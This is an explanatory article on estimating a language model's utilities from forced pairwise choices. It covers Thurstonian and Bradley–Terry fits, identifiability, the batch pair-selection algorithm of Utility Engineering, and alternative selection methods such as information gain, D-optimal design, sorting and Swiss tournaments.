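# Measuring an AI model's preferences with adaptively chosen pairwise comparisons: pair selection, cost, stopping, and use in the study of model internals

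## From a model's choices to a utility for each item

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When someone repeatedly offers a model the same two tasks or outcomes, it often picks the same one each time. Researchers treat these regularities as preferences and try to measure them by recording the model's choices between many pairs of items. Each item is a task the model could do or an outcome it could favour. A statistical fit then gives every item a number, called its utility, so that the difference between two items' utilities predicts how often the model will choose one over the other.

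The statistical methods for turning choices into utilities long predate language models. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), one of several recent studies to apply them to language models, traces them to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927 and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The difficulty with language models is the number of items. A set of 500 items contains 124,750 different pairs and a set of 6,000 contains about 18 million, so researchers ask about a small share of the pairs. Many use active learning, in which the answers so far determine which pairs to ask about next.

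In this literature, "preference" describes behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the word to mean that a model's choices look as if they came from an ordering of the items, and makes no claim about the mechanism.

Several later studies take their procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety. It had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, and tested whether each model's choices fit a single set of utilities. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92.0% of choices on pairs not used in the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 6,000 tasks and two open-weight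 models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, to get utilities as targets for probes, which are simple functions that read a quantity off a model's internal state. An earlier post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, covers 10,000 tasks on Gemma and includes the prompt.

### Two kinds of question

Mazeika and colleagues present the model with two options as observations about the state of the world and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Option A might be "You receive a kayak" and option B "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt ends with an instruction to answer with only the letter. Because the options are observations, the answer depends on what the model already believes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation when comparing utilities across models. In their example,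 a model that believes cancer has a cure may assign a low utility to the news that a cure exists.

The prompt in the Gemma post instead begins, "You will be given two tasks. Choose one and complete it." The model has to start its answer with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then do that task. The tasks come from five public collections, which include real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

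Economists separate stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. Mazeika and colleagues describe their own method as mainly the stated kind. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that a choice between tasks counts as a revealed preference if the model has to perform the task it picks, much as economists make a subject's choice count by paying out on it. When the tasks were long pieces of professional work, they stopped the output after 300 tokens to save money. The model wasn't warned about the cut-off, so it still chose as if it would have to do the whole task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the term more loosely, counting a single forced token as a revealed preference even though the answer has no consequences. Under the stricter definition,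 which is more informative, the Mazeika prompt yields stated preferences and the Gilg prompt yields revealed ones.

Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes, and all 28 fits predicted held-out choices with more than 85% accuracy. The study then gave models a task framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking, but this made no reliable difference to the models' work. Wang and colleagues cite a similar attempt by Zhou and Ackerman, which also found no reliable effect. These results may mean that stated utilities are shallow, or that the models were already doing their best work and no promise could have improved it. However, Mazeika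 and colleagues posed open-ended questions and found that their largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities do carry over to some answers outside the two-option format.

Revealed preferences can be measured for fewer kinds of items, though. A model can do a task, but it cannot lower global poverty on request, so researchers can usually get only a stated choice for outcomes like that.

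### Why forced choices

Asking the model to rate each item from 1 to 10 gives coarse ratings that are hard to keep consistent, though it takes only one prompt per item and no pair selection. With 6,000 tasks, an average of 600 would share each rating, and the ratings could not separate them. The model also rates each item without seeing the others, so a 7 in one prompt may not mean the same as a 7 in another. A comparison doesn't need a consistent scale, because the model sees both items at once.

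Ratings can also depend on how the model expresses them. In the Gemma post, the model rated 200 tasks in three response formats while the researcher intervened on its internal state. The same intervention clearly changed the ratings in two formats but not in the third. This is thin evidence from one model. Forced choice is also a format, and Gilg and colleagues cite a warning by Khan and co-authors that the format of the question affects what the researcher measures.

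A forced choice gives a model no direct way to express indifference. Researchers detect indifference by repeating the question, since a model with no preference should choose each option about half the time, provided that it does not favour whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. How often the model chooses each option also indicates the strength of its preference, which a single answer cannot show.

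### When utilities exist

Numbers can represent a set of preferences exactly if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two items, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

Chawla and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, made intransitive choices when it had to pick which of two people a runaway car would hit. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If a number U for each person predicted these choices, it would have to satisfy U(athlete) > U(executive), U(executive) > U(old woman) and U(old woman) > U(athlete), which is impossible.

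If the preferences are complete and transitive, suitable numbers always exist for a finite set of items, because the items can be ranked and numbered from the bottom up. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. For example, the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 1,000 describe the same ranking, so the distances between utilities have no meaning at this stage.

Cycles are rare in large models. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in one triple out of four on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues reported a rate below 1% for the largest models they tested. Wang and colleagues, whose models had to act on their choices, also found fewer cycles in more capable models.

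### Two models of noisy choice

Even a model with a settled ranking does not answer the same way every time, and a fit has to allow for this. The Thurstonian model treats the utility of each item as a normal random variable with mean μ and variance σ². Every comparison draws one value for x and one for y, independently, and the higher draw wins. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets out, the difference between two such draws is itself normal: its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance is the sum of the variances. The probability that x wins is the probability that this difference exceeds zero:

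P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Researchers usually report the mean μ as the item's utility. The variance describes how erratic the choices involving that item are. If two items have means one unit apart and each has variance 1, the formula gives Φ(1/√2) ≈ Φ(0.707), or about a 76% chance that the model chooses the item with the higher mean.

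The Gemma post uses a simpler form of the model, Φ(μA − μB), in which a one-unit gap means the higher-utility item is chosen about 84% of the time. This is the Thurstonian model with variances that add up to 1 instead of 2, so only the unit of utility differs. A gap of 1 in the post corresponds to a gap of 1.41 in a study such as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which sets every σ to 1.

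The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one and gives each item a single score θ:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θx − θy))

Each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and a one-unit gap gives 73%.

| Difference in utility | Thurstonian, both variances 1 | Simpler form, Φ(difference) | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 69% | 62% |
| 1 | 76% | 84% | 73% |
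| 2 | 92% | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | 98% | 99.9% | 95% |

Wang and colleagues convert their Bradley–Terry scores into Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings. One unit of θ is about 174 points. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question typically exceeded 600 points, and at 600 points the model has a 97% chance of choosing the favourite.

Before a language model emits a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate token. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of "A" against "B" is a logistic function of the difference between their logits. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* builds on this relationship, which guarantees the logistic form only for one pair at a time. Bradley–Terry makes the much stronger assumption that each item has a single number, which stays the same whichever item it is compared with, and that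 the logit difference for every pair equals the difference between the two items' numbers.

Chawla and colleagues tested one such assumption, that the noise follows the same distribution for every item, on seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. Under this assumption, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than sampling error allows, and they still broke it when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. The researchers propose that each model mixes several internally consistent orderings and uses different ones for different answers. A mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry scale, but in eight of the 28 fits to models, one ordering had nearly all the weight.

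This counts only partly against the Thurstonian utilities of Mazeika and colleagues, because their version gives each item its own variance and so does not have to obey the rule. For example, if x has mean 2 and variance 9, y has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and z has mean 0 and variance 0.5, then x beats y 63% of the time and y beats z 84% of the time, but x beats z only 74% of the time. Their version still cannot produce a cycle, because an item with a higher mean always beats one with a lower mean more than half the time. The athlete, the executive and the old woman therefore fit neither model. A single utility per item is best treated as an approximation, and held-out accuracy measures how good it is.

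### Fitting the numbers

Researchers find the utilities by maximum likelihood, which means they search for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If the model chose x over y in k of n responses, and the current utilities give that choice a probability p, the pair adds k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p) to a total. A computer adjusts all the utilities together until the total stops rising.

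With a single pair, the gap in utility follows directly from the win rate. If x wins 15 responses out of 20, the best estimate of p is 75%, which means a gap of 0.95 under the Thurstonian model with variances of 1. If y also beats z 15 times out of 20, the two gaps add up to 1.91, which predicts that x will beat z about 18 times in 20. If x wins only 17, no set of means matches all three results while the variances stay at 1, so the fitted means are a compromise. Every pair in a large run constrains the utilities in this way, so the fit can place two items relative to each other even if they were never compared. In the main experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, 8,965 pairs determine 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes.

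The frequencies used in the fit are themselves noisy. When the same authors simulated a model that picked letters at random, the average pair still showed a "preference" of 58.7%, about what 20 coin flips produce by chance. The fit averages out much of this noise because no single pair has much influence on it. A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can avoid sampling altogether, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses the probabilities of the two answers directly.

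### What the choices leave undetermined

Both models use only differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every item changes no prediction. The researcher therefore has to pick an origin, usually by making the utilities average zero. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) treats such a constraint as part of the definition of the estimate. Zero is then the average for this particular set of items, so a negative utility does not show that the AI model dislikes the item, and an item at 2 is not twice as good as an item at 1.

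The scale is a convention as well. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in a Thurstonian fit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Setting σ to 1 fixes the scale by making noise the unit of measurement. A more decisive model then gets a wider spread of utilities than a hesitant one, even if both rank the items in the same order. Many comparisons between sets of utilities therefore use a correlation, which does not depend on shift or scale.

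Some data sets have no finite solution. Suppose that x wins all 20 responses against y, and that these are the only data on x. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 3 gives this record a probability of 38%, a gap of 5 gives 87%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.9%. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. This also happens when every item in one group always beats the items it meets in another. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) gives a condition that rules this out. If each recorded win is an arrow from winner to loser, and a path of arrows leads from each item to every other, the fit has exactly one solution. Those paths depend on upsets, and a decisive language model produces few of them. GPT-4o chose its preferred outcome 90.3% of the time in the average pair. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency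 of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) studies this harder setting, in which win probabilities approach 0 or 1 and each item meets only some of the others.

The practical remedy is regularisation, which pulls scores slightly towards moderate values. Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the square of each score. When they separately fit a curve to how often a model picks the shorter of two jobs, they add a few invented observations, half wins and half losses, so that the curve stays finite when one length always wins. Both methods give usable numbers, but the extreme values depend partly on the regularisation. Adding one invented win and one invented loss to a 20–0 record gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 3.0, while adding two of each gives 2.4. So the order of the top items is more trustworthy than the distance between them.

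A run can also fail to connect its items. If it compares 250 tasks only with each other and 250 outcomes only with each other, adding 5 to the utility of every task would not change the predictions for any of those comparisons. The data therefore cannot show whether the model prefers a given task to a given outcome. A regularised fit will still produce 500 utilities, and because its penalty pulls both groups towards zero, they will appear to share a scale even though no comparison links them.

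In principle, one pair that crosses the divide is enough to link the two sides, provided each item in the pair wins at least once. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* notes that for a fixed set of items, the estimates converge on the true values if the pairs connect all the items and the number of responses to every pair keeps growing. In a real run, relying on a single linking pair is risky because any error in that pair shifts the utilities of 250 items at once. The same paper describes work by Chen that relates the error in a utility difference to electrical resistance. If each pair is a wire, the resistance between two items is low when many short routes connect them and high when they are at opposite ends of a single long chain. The higher the resistance, the less accurately the difference is measured. The accuracy of a utility therefore depends on which pairs the researcher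 chose as well as on how many.

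## How the standard algorithm chooses the next pair

Mazeika and colleagues choose pairs in batches. The algorithm starts with a small random set of pairs, fits utilities to the model's answers, and uses that rough fit to pick the next pairs. It favours pairs whose items have similar utilities and have appeared in few comparisons so far. After each batch, it refits all the utilities and picks again.

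### The steps

The algorithm has five settings.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| d | 2 | Starting comparisons per item |
| P | 10 | Percentage of unsampled pairs that pass the gap filter |
| Q | 20 | Percentage of unsampled pairs that pass the degree filter |
| κ | 500 | Pairs per batch |
| α | 1.5 | Factor by which P and Q grow if too few pairs pass |

A run goes as follows:

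1. Treat the items as points and draw lines between them at random until every point has exactly d lines. Mathematicians call this a random d-regular graph. With d = 2, every item gets two partners.
2. Put these pairs to the model and fit a Thurstonian model to the answers.
3. List every pair that the model has not yet seen. For each one, compute the gap between the two fitted means, |μ̂x − μ̂y|, and the sum of the two items' degrees, where an item's degree is the number of pairs it has been in so far.
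4. Keep the pairs that are both in the lowest P% of gaps and in the lowest Q% of degree sums.
5. If too few pairs pass, multiply P and Q by α and filter again.
6. Draw up to κ of the surviving pairs at random. If there are still fewer than κ, fill the batch with random pairs from the rest.
7. Put the batch to the model, add the answers to the data, refit, and go back to step 3.

The loop runs (2N log₂ N) / κ times, rounded down, where N is the number of items. The algorithm doesn't check whether the utilities have settled.

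### A run with 500 items

The starting graph uses 500 of the 124,750 possible pairs, since each item has two partners and each pair involves two items. Of the remaining 124,250 pairs, the gap filter keeps about 12,400. If an item's degree were unrelated to how close it was to other items, the degree filter would keep a fifth of those, or about 2,500. The algorithm draws 500 of these at random.

In the first batch, however, every item has a degree of two, so every pair has a degree sum of four and the degree filter cannot rank them. The published algorithm does not specify how to treat ties. If all tied pairs pass, the first batch is a random draw from the 12,400 close pairs.

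For 500 items, 2N log₂ N is about 8,966. Dividing by the batch size of 500 and rounding down gives 17 batches, which together with the 500 starting pairs make 9,000 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues report 8,965, which is 2N log₂ N rounded down, so their figure is probably the nominal budget rather than a count of the pairs. The difference is under 0.4% and has no practical effect. By the end of the run, the model has compared about 7% of all possible pairs, and each item has been compared with 36 others on average.

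The defaults work better for sets of this size than for small ones. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, and the formula allows one batch of 500. To fill it from the 1,175 pairs that remain after the start, the algorithm has to relax its filters four times, until they admit the closer half of all pairs. It then selects most of that half at once, based on a single rough fit. Adaptive selection with 50 items requires a much smaller batch.

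### Two rounds by hand

A smaller example with five tasks shows how the two filters interact. The tasks are writing a poem, debugging a program, translating a letter, filling in a spreadsheet and writing spam. They form ten pairs. If each task has two partners, the starting graph has to be a single ring, here poem–letter–spam–program–spreadsheet and back to poem. Suppose the first fit gives the poem a utility of 1.2, the program 0.8, the letter 0.3, the spreadsheet −0.6 and the spam −1.7, with equal variances such that one task beats another with probability Φ(difference in utility). The default percentages would keep almost none of these pairs, so in this example each filter keeps half the pairs, rounded down, and each batch contains one pair.

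Five pairs remain after the start. The two closest are poem–program, with a gap of 0.4, and program–letter, with a gap of 0.5. All the degrees are equal, so the algorithm picks one of the two at random, say poem–program. The fit predicts that the model will choose the poem in about 13 of 20 responses, but it chooses the program in 11. Suppose the refit moves both to 1.0 and leaves the others where they were. Four pairs now remain:

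| Pair | Gap | Degree sum | Passes gap filter | Passes degree filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program–letter | 0.7 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Letter–spreadsheet | 0.9 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Spreadsheet–spam | 1.1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Poem–spam | 2.7 | 5 | No | No |

The algorithm picks letter–spreadsheet. Program–letter is closer, but the program has already had three comparisons. If the batch needed two pairs, the algorithm would multiply both percentages by 1.5. Each filter would then keep three of the four pairs, and spreadsheet–spam would also pass. Leaving out poem–spam for now loses little, because the fit already gives the poem a 99.7% chance of winning.

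### Why close pairs are informative

If the fit already predicts that x will beat y 99% of the time, one more win for x barely changes the estimate, whereas either answer shifts it when the two items are evenly matched. This is the reason for the gap filter. Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probability of the data is to a parameter, makes this precise. With many responses, the variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by the total information, so more information means a smaller error.

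Let z be the standardised difference between two items, (μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²), so that x wins with probability Φ(z). Let φ(z) be the height of the normal curve at z, which is also the slope of Φ at that point. If x wins, the log-probability of the response changes with z at the rate φ/Φ. If x loses, the rate is −φ/(1 − Φ). The Fisher information of one response is the average of the squares of these rates, weighted by how often each result occurs:

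I(z) = Φ · (φ/Φ)² + (1 − Φ) · (φ/(1 − Φ))² = φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

| z | Chance that x wins | Information per response | Responses needed to match 20 at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 20 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 29 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 97 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | about 870 |

A comparison therefore loses little information when the gap is moderate, but gives almost none when the gap is wide, so the filter only has to avoid wide gaps, not find exact ties. Stanford's course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* also uses Fisher information as its main tool for choosing comparisons. It estimates that this could save 80% of annotation cost, though that figure is for feedback from people.

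A chain of close comparisons usually measures a long distance better than a direct comparison does, so a run made up of close pairs can measure the distance between the best and worst items well even though it rarely compares them directly. Suppose that two items are 3 units apart in z and that a researcher can collect 60 responses. If all 60 go to that pair, the standard error of the gap is about 1.07. If two other items sit at equal steps between them and each of the three steps gets 20 responses, the standard error of the whole gap is only 0.58. These are large-sample approximations, and the direct figure is less reliable because a pair this uneven will often produce 60 wins out of 60, which gives no finite estimate.

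### What the degree filter adds

The gap filter alone would choose most pairs from the middle of the scale, where items are crowded together. If the utilities of 500 items follow a normal curve, the closest 10% of pairs have gaps below about 0.18 standard deviations. An item at the centre has about 70 others within that distance, but an item 2.5 standard deviations out has about three. Without a degree filter, the most liked and most disliked items would get few comparisons, even though they are often the ones a researcher cares about most.

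An extra comparison also reduces the error in an item's estimated utility more when the item has had few comparisons. If the utilities of its opponents were known exactly and all of them were evenly matched with it, an item with two comparisons of 20 responses each would have a standard error of about 0.20 in standardised units. A third comparison would reduce this to 0.16. For an item with 36 comparisons, one more would reduce the error only from 0.047 to 0.046.

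The degree filter only partly remedies the shortage at the extremes, because a pair has to pass both filters. Once an extreme item has been compared with its few close neighbours, its remaining pairs all have wide gaps. These pairs come to fill the lowest degree sums, while pairs from the middle of the scale fill the smallest gaps, so fewer pairs pass both filters than the 2,500 expected if the filters were independent. If too few pass to fill a batch, the algorithm relaxes P and Q, and extreme items can be compared with more distant ones. Otherwise, the extreme items still have fewer comparisons than other items. Users can check for this by listing each item's final degree, which requires no extra comparisons.

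### Where the rule can go wrong

The algorithm uses the first fit to choose the next 500 pairs, but this fit is crude because each item has met only two random opponents. An item is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst of the three, so if the model chooses decisively, about a third of the items win both comparisons, a third lose both, and a third win one and lose one. A good item that happens to meet two better ones will look bad, and the algorithm will match it with items near the bottom. Beating them easily moves the item up the scale but gives little indication of how far up it belongs, so later batches have to find its level against stronger opponents. These early errors waste comparisons, but they should fade as long as the item keeps getting new opponents.

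The starting graph can also be disconnected. When every item has exactly two partners, the graph consists of one or more rings. If all such graphs on 500 items are equally likely, the chance of a single ring is about 8%, and the average number of rings is a little over three. No comparison links the rings at this stage, so the first fit's gaps between items on different rings are meaningless, but the gap filter still uses them.

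This problem is usually short-lived, because the first batch of 500 pairs will almost always include some that link different rings, and later batches only add links. Shuffling the items and comparing each with the next would easily avoid it, since this connects all the items with 499 pairs, one fewer than the default start uses. *bayesian btl adaptive pairing design*, a design document for a different adaptive procedure, requires the starting comparisons to connect all the items.

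Selection ignores the fitted variances as well. The gap filter looks at the raw difference between means, but the information that a response gives about that difference is I(z) divided by σx² + σy². Three pairs with the same gap of 0.5 can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| σx² + σy² | z | Chance that x wins | Information about the gap, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | over 99.99% | 0.0008 |
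| 0.25 | 1 | 84% | 1.75 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 57% | 0.07 |

With a total variance of 0.01, the result is almost certain in advance. At a variance of 9, the choices are so erratic that about 25 responses are needed to learn as much about the means as one response provides at a variance of 0.25. The gap filter ignores variance, so it rates all three pairs equally. This is reasonable early in a run, because the first fit estimates 1,000 parameters from 500 results and its variances are little better than guesses. The variance estimates should be better by the last few batches, and a rule that used them could choose better pairs.

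Finally, the algorithm collects all 20 responses for a pair at once and never returns to it, even if the result contradicts the rest of the data. This matters less because Mazeika and colleagues report that collecting more than 20 responses per pair had little effect on the utilities in their preliminary experiments. Comparing an item with a new opponent also tests whether its utility holds elsewhere on the scale, which repeating an old pair cannot do. But a researcher who wants to know whether a surprising result was a fluke has to repeat the comparison outside the algorithm.

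### The comparison with random pairs

Mazeika and colleagues say that this algorithm is more accurate than choosing pairs at random for the same number of queries, and refer the reader to an appendix. The appendix describes the procedure but gives no figures for the comparison, either in the February 2025 preprint or in the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The size of the advantage is therefore unknown, as is the number of models and item sets they tested it on.

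Fisher information gives a rough idea of how much the algorithm can gain over random selection. GPT-4o chose its preferred outcome about 90% of the time in the average pair. A pair with a 90% win rate yields about 0.34 per response, while an evenly matched pair yields 0.64, nearly twice as much. The advantage could be larger, because the 90% average may include many nearly certain pairs that yield almost nothing. It could also be smaller, because the algorithm uses an imperfect fit to identify close pairs, and some of the pairs it picks are not close.

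Getting more information from each response may raise held-out accuracy only slightly. Mazeika and colleagues always evaluate the fit on randomly sampled pairs, which is right if the aim is to describe the model's preferences across the whole set. But most random pairs are far apart in utility, and even a rough fit predicts those correctly. Active selection mainly improves the order of items that are close together, and such pairs make up a small share of the test. Two fits could therefore have nearly the same held-out accuracy even if one ranked neighbouring items much better. A fair comparison would report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs, or check how well each method recovers known utilities in a simulation.

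Because a single utility per item only approximates the model's choices, the fitted utilities depend partly on which choices are in the data. An actively chosen data set gives extra weight to choices between similar items, so it can produce somewhat different utilities than a random one, however many responses the researcher collects.

### Pseudolabels

Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step. After the final batch, the researcher can find pairs that the model never saw but whose winner the fit predicts with very high confidence. The researcher then adds these predicted winners, called pseudolabels, to the data as if the model had chosen them, and refits once more. The paper does not give the confidence threshold or report results with and without the step.

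Pseudolabels contain no new evidence about the model, because they come entirely from the fit. If the fit gives x a 97% chance of winning and the label is also 97%, the refit leaves the utilities unchanged because they already match the label. If the label instead counts as a certain win, the refit widens the gap between the two options' utilities to bring the prediction closer to 100%. Across all the pairs labelled this way, this stretches the utility scale and makes the model look more decisive than its answers were.

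Pseudolabels can outnumber the model's real answers. After a run on 500 items, about 115,750 pairs remain unsampled, or about 13 for every pair the model has answered. If a fifth of them pass the threshold, there are more than two pseudolabels for every answered pair. Pseudolabels also reinforce the mistake when the fit has misplaced an item. A researcher who uses this step should keep the utilities from before it for comparison and compute held-out accuracy only on pairs the model answered.

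## Other ways to choose pairs, and when adaptivity helps

The two filters of the standard algorithm are a rough substitute for calculating how much an answer about a pair would improve the fitted utilities. Other methods do this calculation in full, but they differ in what counts as an improvement. Some are designed to estimate the distances between items accurately, others to get the order right, and others to find only the best few items. A researcher who wants to use utilities as targets for probes needs accurate distances, because the probe has to predict the numbers themselves.

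### Expected information gain

A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over each item's utility instead of a single best estimate. The variance of this distribution describes the researcher's uncertainty about the utility. It is not the variance in a Thurstonian fit, which describes how erratic the model's choices are. For each candidate pair, the method works out what the distribution would become if x won and if y won, and measures how far each result is from the current distribution. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The expected information gain weights the two results by their predicted chances:

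Gain(x, y) = P(x wins) · KL(distribution if x wins ‖ current) + P(y wins) · KL(distribution if y wins ‖ current)

The gain, like Fisher information, is small when the result is almost certain. It is largest when the result is hard to predict and the utilities are still uncertain.

*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) introduces ASAP, an algorithm based on this rule, for experiments in which people judge images and videos. The full calculation is slow because each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs needs two trial updates, and each update takes time proportional to n plus the number of answers so far. ASAP skips most pairs whose result is nearly certain, which saves up to 80% of the computing.

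ASAP also chooses pairs in batches. It treats each pair as a line whose length is one divided by the pair's gain, then finds the set of lines with the shortest total length that connects all the items (a minimum spanning tree). For 500 items this gives 499 pairs, almost exactly the standard algorithm's batch size, and every item appears at least once. In simulations with 20 items, these batches gave more accurate utilities than picking the single best pair each time. Picking single pairs compared some items far more often than others.

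With 200 simulated items, ASAP reached a set level of error in the distances between items after 7,065 comparisons, while an earlier information-gain method, Hybrid-MST, needed 10,550. But when Mikhailiuk and colleagues scored the methods on order alone, the information-gain methods had no clear advantage over sorting.

### D-optimal design

With many items, Fisher information becomes a matrix with one row and one column per item. Its inverse approximates Σ, the matrix of variances and covariances of the errors in the utilities. D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of the information matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid, the region of utilities that fit the data. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses this criterion because it suits estimating all the parameters together.

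Stanford's course text gives a short formula for what one more response adds under Bradley–Terry:

Gain(x, y) = log(1 + p(1 − p) · V), where V = Σxx + Σyy − 2Σxy

Here p is the predicted chance that x wins, and V is the variance of the error in the difference between the two utilities. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for close pairs, so it has much the same effect as the gap filter. V is large for poorly measured pairs, so it has roughly the same effect as the degree filter. But V is also large when two items each have many comparisons but are weakly connected to each other, because it is the resistance between them in the electrical picture described earlier. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for training reward models (models that score a language model's answers), describes the same balance between exploring and avoiding trivial pairs.

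When the distribution over utilities is roughly normal, its entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, depends only on the determinant of the covariance matrix Σ. D-optimal selection therefore approximates selection by expected information gain, and it takes little computation. Updating Σ takes about n² operations per pair, and so does scoring all the candidates. The update uses the predicted chance p and does not depend on which option wins, so a researcher can choose a whole batch of pairs before the model answers any of them. The researcher picks the best pair, updates Σ as if the response had arrived, and then picks the next.

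### Sorting with noisy answers

Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, picks a random item as a pivot and compares every other item with it. It puts the losers on one side and the winners on the other, then repeats this within each side. Items that stay together after several splits tend to have similar utilities, so the algorithm ends up comparing close items without fitting utilities.

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, propose sorting the items repeatedly until the budget runs out. The researcher then discards the sorted lists and fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. With 1,000 items, their implementation chose a pair in less than 10 microseconds by sorting, compared with 0.5 seconds by smallest gap and 40 to 71 seconds by information gain. All comparisons with the same pivot can run in parallel,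 and so can the sorting of the two sides after a split.

They also prove that sorting works with noisy answers. If utilities are spread evenly and answers follow Bradley–Terry, one run of Quicksort places items within a bounded distance of their true ranks on average, however long the list. Combining many runs ranks nearly all items correctly, with the share of errors shrinking to zero as n grows. This takes on the order of n log⁶ n comparisons, whereas random pairs need on the order of n². The second result matters only for enormous sets, because even at 6,000 items log⁶ n is about 430,000, which makes n log⁶ n far larger than n².

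Their experiments are more informative about sets of practical size. One used 6,120 animated images, with answers generated by a model fitted to real votes. Sorting with Mergesort, a related algorithm, needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy. A low-compute version of smallest-gap selection compared each item with its two nearest neighbours in every round. After a million comparisons, its ranking error was more than five times that of random pairs, probably because comparisons between neighbours form a long chain, in which an item placed far from its true position takes many rounds to move back. The standard algorithm allows wider gaps, so shorter chains of comparisons link distant items.

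### Swiss tournaments and ratings

A Swiss tournament, a format from chess, pairs items at random in the first round. In each later round, it pairs every item with a new one that has a similar number of wins. *SABER-Math* (2026) runs 20 rounds in which a language model judges which of two mathematical texts is more relevant to a query, and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Choosing the pairs for a round only requires sorting the items by wins, and all the comparisons in a round can run at once. With 500 items, a round has 250 pairs, so 36 rounds would use the same 9,000 pairs as the standard algorithm. Every item would have exactly 36 comparisons, including the extreme items that the standard algorithm can compare too rarely.

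Rating systems replace the win count with a running score. Elo, for example, raises the winner's rating by an amount proportional to how unexpected the win was:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. These ratings depend on the order of the matches, so they are better for choosing opponents than for reporting utilities. *HumorRank* (2026), which has language models judge jokes, pairs contestants with similar temporary scores, preferring pairs it has sampled least. It computes the final ratings separately, with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the matches.

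### Gaussian processes

The methods so far don't use similarities between items. A Gaussian process does, by assuming that items with similar features have similar utilities. The features could be a numerical summary of each item's text. Suppose the utilities of "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a canoe" each start with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Learning the kayak's exact utility would reduce the variance of the canoe's utility to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 before the AI model had answered any questions about canoes.

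The selection rule in Stanford's text is expected information gain in another form:

Gain(x, y) = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the utilities were known

The first term is large when the result is hard to predict. The second removes pairs whose result would be a coin flip even with perfect knowledge, so the rule does not waste responses on pairs between which the model is indifferent. The aim is an accurate utility function over the whole space of items, including those never compared. Computing time grows as n³, and the text recommends approximations beyond about 1,000 data points and simpler linear models when items have very many features. The method also builds into the measurements the assumption that similar texts have similar utilities. This is a drawback for studying model internals because it could make utilities look easier to predict from text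 than they are.

| Method | Main aim | Computing per selection | Pairs that can run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (ASAP) | Accurate distances | About n² × (n + answers so far), before shortcuts | n − 1 |
| D-optimal design | All utilities jointly | About n² per pair | Any number |
| Repeated sorting | Full order | Almost none | Up to n − 1 at the first split, then each side in parallel |
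| Swiss tournament | Full order | One sort per round | n/2 |
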